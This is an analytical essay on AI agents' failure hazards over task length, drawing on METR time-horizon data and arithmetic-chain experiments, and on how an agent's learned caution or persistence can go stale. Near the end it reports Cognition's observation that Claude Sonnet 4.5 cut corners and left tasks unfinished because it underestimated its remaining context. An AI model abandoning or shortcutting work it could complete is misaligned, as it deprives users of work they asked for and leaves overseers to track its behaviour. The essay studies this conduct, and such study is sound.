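A fixed habit does not hurt an agent's performance as long as the agent is as reliable as it was in training. It can do so when the same model works with different tools or on different tasks, where its reliability may differ. How much its behaviour should then change depends partly on whether the risk of failing stays constant through a task, which researchers disagree about.

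### A half-life for agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

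Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, like q^n with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

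The hazard would be constant if a task had many parts and failing any one of them failed the whole. Ord took the good fit of the constant-hazard model as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

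In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but k hardly changed. Ord also warned that the data can't show how well agents do on very short tasks. The Weibull curve and the curve METR uses fit about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

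### What success rates by length can't show

These curves compare different tasks, so a falling curve is weak evidence about what happens within one task. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. Then 42% of attempts at one-hour tasks fail. Of the attempts that would survive a two-hour task, only 13% would fail if the task were an hour longer, because nearly all of them are at the easier kind of task. The hazard therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each one.

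Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that if the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced the curve exactly, and so could tasks with rising hazards. In Zhao's model, a fitted Weibull shape parameter k of 0.6 shows only that the true k within a task is at least 0.6.

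In METR's data, a model's reliability appears to vary a great deal between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a task of the same kind that is twice as long, so the probability that both attempts succeed should equal the probability of succeeding once at the longer task. The single task that matches two attempts is less than twice as long if the hazard rises during tasks, and more than twice as long if it falls.

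Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard. Pairs of attempts from different batches suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five strong models with enough data in the newer release. But when Zhao used all pairs of attempts and kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, the results did not suggest a rising hazard for any of the ten strong models.

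### The same steps in a longer task

Reading any of these results as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that the first half hour of a two-hour task is as risky as a half-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of arithmetic. Each prompt gave a starting number and two lists of coefficients. To get the next number, the model multiplied the current one by an entry from the first list and added an entry from the second. A 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain.

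Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. The drop recurred in three more experiments with new chains. In one of them, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

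With a longer chain, the model receives longer lists and also has to produce more answers. Zhao separated these two effects by giving some prompts the long lists but asking for only the first half of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, although they added just 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more answers lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which chance could explain, though an earlier experiment had found 3.7. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and asking for more answers lowered it by 11.4. The prompts that asked for fewer answers also contained an extra instruction, which could have contributed to the differences between requests.

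In every experiment where Zhao checked, at least some of the long chains were also more likely to fail in their second half than in their first. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its failure rates fell to roughly those of a short chain.

Arithmetic chains are not agent tasks, and the models had no investment to choose. But if agents respond to longer inputs in a similar way, an early investment could raise the error rate of the work that follows it. The coding agent with q = 0.999 succeeds in about 83% of episodes if it writes a test suite and 67% if it doesn't. Suppose the suite and its output clutter the agent's context and raise the risk of a fatal error in each of the fifty later steps from 0.1% to 0.5%. The agent would then succeed in only 68% of episodes if it writes the suite, barely more than the 67% without it.

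### Which discount each shape calls for

The agent in Case C can submit a draft or improve it. If it has a half-life of two hours of human task time and the improvement takes one more hour, it should apply a discount of S(t + 1)/S(t), the chance that an agent that has survived t hours will survive the next hour. The agent doesn't need to know whether it has already made a fatal mistake, because if it has, it will fail whichever option it takes.

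If nothing has gone wrong so far, an agent that submits the draft succeeds with probability 0.5. The table shows the corresponding probability for an agent that continues, depending on when the draft is ready. Each row uses a Weibull curve with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Hazard during the task | Draft ready almost at once | Draft ready after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 0.506 | 0.661 |
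| Constant (k = 1) | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 0.626 | 0.448 |

If the hazard falls over time, the extra hour of work is barely worth the risk at the start but clearly worth it later. The agent should work the extra hour early on if the hazard is rising, but submit the draft if two hours have passed. The choices of an agent that learned a constant discount would not reflect either pattern, although in this example it would choose wrongly only in the bottom right cell.

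On the mixture of easy and hard tasks, an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart succeeds with probability 0.467 if it continues at the start, so it should submit. After two hours, that probability has risen to 0.697, because surviving that long suggests the task is easy. This agent should act as if its hazard were falling, for the same reason that Fedus and colleagues' agents with an unknown hazard should discount hyperbolically. An agent that can recognise the kind of task should ignore how long it has worked, because its probability of success if it continues stays at 0.734 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones.

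The dispute between Ord and Zhao matters most for an agent that can judge how hard its task is. An agent that can't do this can use the overall curve, whatever produced it, as long as it keeps getting the same mix of tasks.

### Agents' time horizons in late 2026

METR published its newest data, from a revised set of tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that would take a person about five working days, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update. The length of the tasks that the strongest models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

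The horizons are uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of the tasks then in use were long enough to challenge the model. The new tasks are longer, but most of their human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

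The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. An investment that adds twenty minutes to a five-minute task may therefore add little risk, even for an agent with a short half-life.

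The shape of the hazard matters even more when one uses a long horizon to judge a short investment. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches a 1% risk of failure after about 35 minutes of human task time if the hazard is constant, but after two minutes if it follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. We therefore can't tell from the 50% horizon alone whether a half-hour investment at the start of a task reduces this agent's chance of success by 1% or by much more.

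Reliability may also be much lower outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates of time horizons at an 80% success rate with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal's account of the comparison, the internal horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes.

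If the hazard were constant within each setting, OpenAI's ratio would mean that internal work carries 33 times as much risk per minute of human task time as test-like tasks. An agent with a half-life of 20 hours on test-like tasks would get through an extra hour without failing 97% of the time on those tasks and 32% of the time on internal work. In Case C, it should improve the draft on test-like tasks, where continuing is worth 0.77, and submit it on internal work, where continuing is worth 0.25.

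Some of the gap probably has a different cause. An agent that misunderstands what a colleague wants, or is given an impossible task, will fail however few steps it takes. Such failures shorten the measured horizon, as the risk per step does, but they give the agent no reason to avoid extra steps. The discount should therefore include only the risk per step.

### How a habit goes stale

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but much of what determines its reliability can still change. In Case C, an agent trained at q = 0.95 learns to submit its draft, because submitting succeeds 50% of the time and continuing to improve the draft succeeds only 47.9% of the time. Better tools then raise the agent's reliability to 0.99. Continuing would now succeed 72.4% of the time, but the agent still submits. It is still allowing for its earlier, higher risk of failing, just as SARSA's agent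 still allows for random moves after they stop.

The reverse error does much less harm here. An agent trained at q = 0.99 learns to continue, and if its reliability drops to 0.95, it succeeds 47.9% of the time instead of 50%, a loss of 2 percentage points compared with 22 for the overcautious agent. The loss is small because 0.95 is just below the break-even point of 0.954, where the choice hardly matters. If reliability drops to 0.90 instead, continuing succeeds only 28% of the time, and the persistent agent also loses 22 points. The loss depends on how far reliability moves past the break-even point, not simply on how much it changes.

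A developer can move an agent past that point without changing the model. Suppose the agent still makes a fatal error at 5% of steps, but the program that runs it now detects half of these errors, undoes them and lets the agent retry the step once. The risk per step falls to 2.6%, and continuing succeeds 61% of the time. If the program could undo every fatal error, continuing would succeed 78% of the time. The agent's habit of submitting early would be wrong in both cases.

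A tighter step limit has the opposite effect. If the program stops the agent after eight more steps and discards unsubmitted work, the ten-step improvement cannot succeed. A habit of continuing would then reduce a 50% chance of success to zero, and greater reliability would not help.

A longer task can lower the chance of success without changing the right choice. Suppose the coding agent's next change takes 500 steps instead of 50, with reliability still at 0.999 and the same effect of tests on correctness. Its chance of success without a test suite falls from 67% to 42%, but with one it is 53%, so the agent should still write the suite. If the change instead takes 50 steps but reliability falls to 0.99, the chance of success is again 42% without the suite, but only 40% with it. An agent that skipped tests because its success rate had fallen would therefore be right when reliability fell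 but wrong when the task got longer.

A new model can also learn outdated habits if developers train it on an older model's episodes. If the risk of failing at each step halves whenever the time horizon doubles, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that risk would fall from 5% to 1% in about eight and a half months. Episodes in which the older agent submitted early would then teach the newer one to be more cautious than it needs to be. Further reinforcement learning should correct this, but only if the new agent still tries continuing often enough to discover that doing so earns more reward.

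### When training could teach an agent to adjust

The same weights can still produce caution in one setting and persistence in another if training included both settings and the agent got more reward by telling them apart.

How much an agent gains by tracking reliability depends on the range of conditions in training. If half the training episodes of Case C run at q = 0.95 and half at q = 0.99, an agent that always continues succeeds 60.1% of the time, and one that continues only at 0.99 succeeds 61.2% of the time. Noise could easily hide a gain of about one percentage point. If the two levels are 0.90 and 0.99, always continuing succeeds 50.1% of the time, while continuing only at 0.99 still succeeds 61.2% of the time. A developer who wants the agent to learn the distinction therefore needs training conditions well above and well below the break-even point, because small variations around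 the usual reliability would add little.

The agent also needs evidence of which setting it is in. Suppose the two settings are equally common, and the agent starts by reading ten files, which can't do any harm. A read fails with an error message 2% of the time in the reliable setting, where q is 0.99, and 20% of the time in the unreliable setting, where q is 0.90. If all ten reads succeed, the agent is probably in the reliable setting and should continue, which is worth 0.67. If one read fails, continuing is worth only 0.45, so the agent should submit its draft. The agent doesn't have to compute these probabilities, because the rule "submit after an error" earns more reward in training than either fixed habit.

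This rule can also fail when conditions change. If a developer adds software that silently retries failed reads, the agent sees no errors in either setting, so it continues in the unreliable one and succeeds 28% of the time. If the files are on a slow network drive, where reads often fail for reasons unrelated to the rest of the work, the agent submits at once, even though continuing would succeed 72% of the time. Varied training replaces the assumption that the agent's reliability stays the same with the assumption that the link between reliability and its visible signs stays the same. That link may hold in more places than any single value of q, but training can't guarantee it.

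Models can learn from failures in context, as the experiment with nine coding contracts showed. But agents in the *FeatureArc* benchmark hardly changed how much they tested after a failed stage, perhaps because they hadn't detected the failure.

### A model that misjudged its remaining context

One case suggests that a model can respond to its situation and still go wrong because it misjudges that situation. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reports that the AI lab Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 change its behaviour as it neared the limit of its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model began to summarise its work and made quicker decisions in order to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when plenty of room remained. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left,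 and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

Cognition addressed the problem by enabling a version with a one-million-token window while capping actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally and stopped taking the shortcuts. Since the usable budget was still 200,000 tokens, the model was most likely responding to its own estimate of the budget. A fixed habit of hurrying after a certain amount of work would not have disappeared when the apparent window grew.

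This is a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Nolan doesn't report how often the model cut work short before or after the change, and the larger window may have changed more than the model's estimate. It is also unknown how training produced the behaviour. If training episodes often ran out of context, the model could have learned to hurry near the limit, and if those limits were tighter than the ones in use, it would behave much as Cognition observed. But the model could also have learned the behaviour from other training data, and neither explanation accounts for the precise but mistaken token counts.

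The remedy replaced an underestimate of the remaining tokens with an overestimate. Suppose an agent has used 160,000 tokens under a cap of 200,000, and improving its draft would take 30,000 more. If it believes that only 20,000 remain, it submits the draft unimproved, even though it had enough tokens to improve it. If it believes that 840,000 remain, it makes the improvement, but it would also start one that takes 60,000 tokens and hit the cap before finishing. Someone else then has to track its token use. Cognition similarly wrote that it now has to plan for when the model will summarise of its own accord and when developers need to step in.

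The mistaken estimate also didn't discourage every kind of investment. Cognition saw the model write notes and summaries for itself more often near the end of its window. An agent that expects to run out of tokens soon has more reason to write notes, which use tokens now but help once the earlier text is no longer available, and less reason to start a long round of checks. Counting only one of these activities could therefore make the model seem either more or less willing to invest.

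Song and colleagues' coding agent could see how many turns it had left and usually stopped shortly before the limit of 150. But it could have done the same without using that count, by learning a fixed habit that suited the limit. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to change the limit after training.

An agent's remaining budget is easier to track than its reliability. The program that runs the agent can count the remaining tokens or turns exactly and print the number in the prompt, which corrects a wrong estimate if the model uses the number. The program can't do this for per-step reliability, which the agent has to infer from its own errors. Errors it doesn't notice make it seem more reliable than it is.
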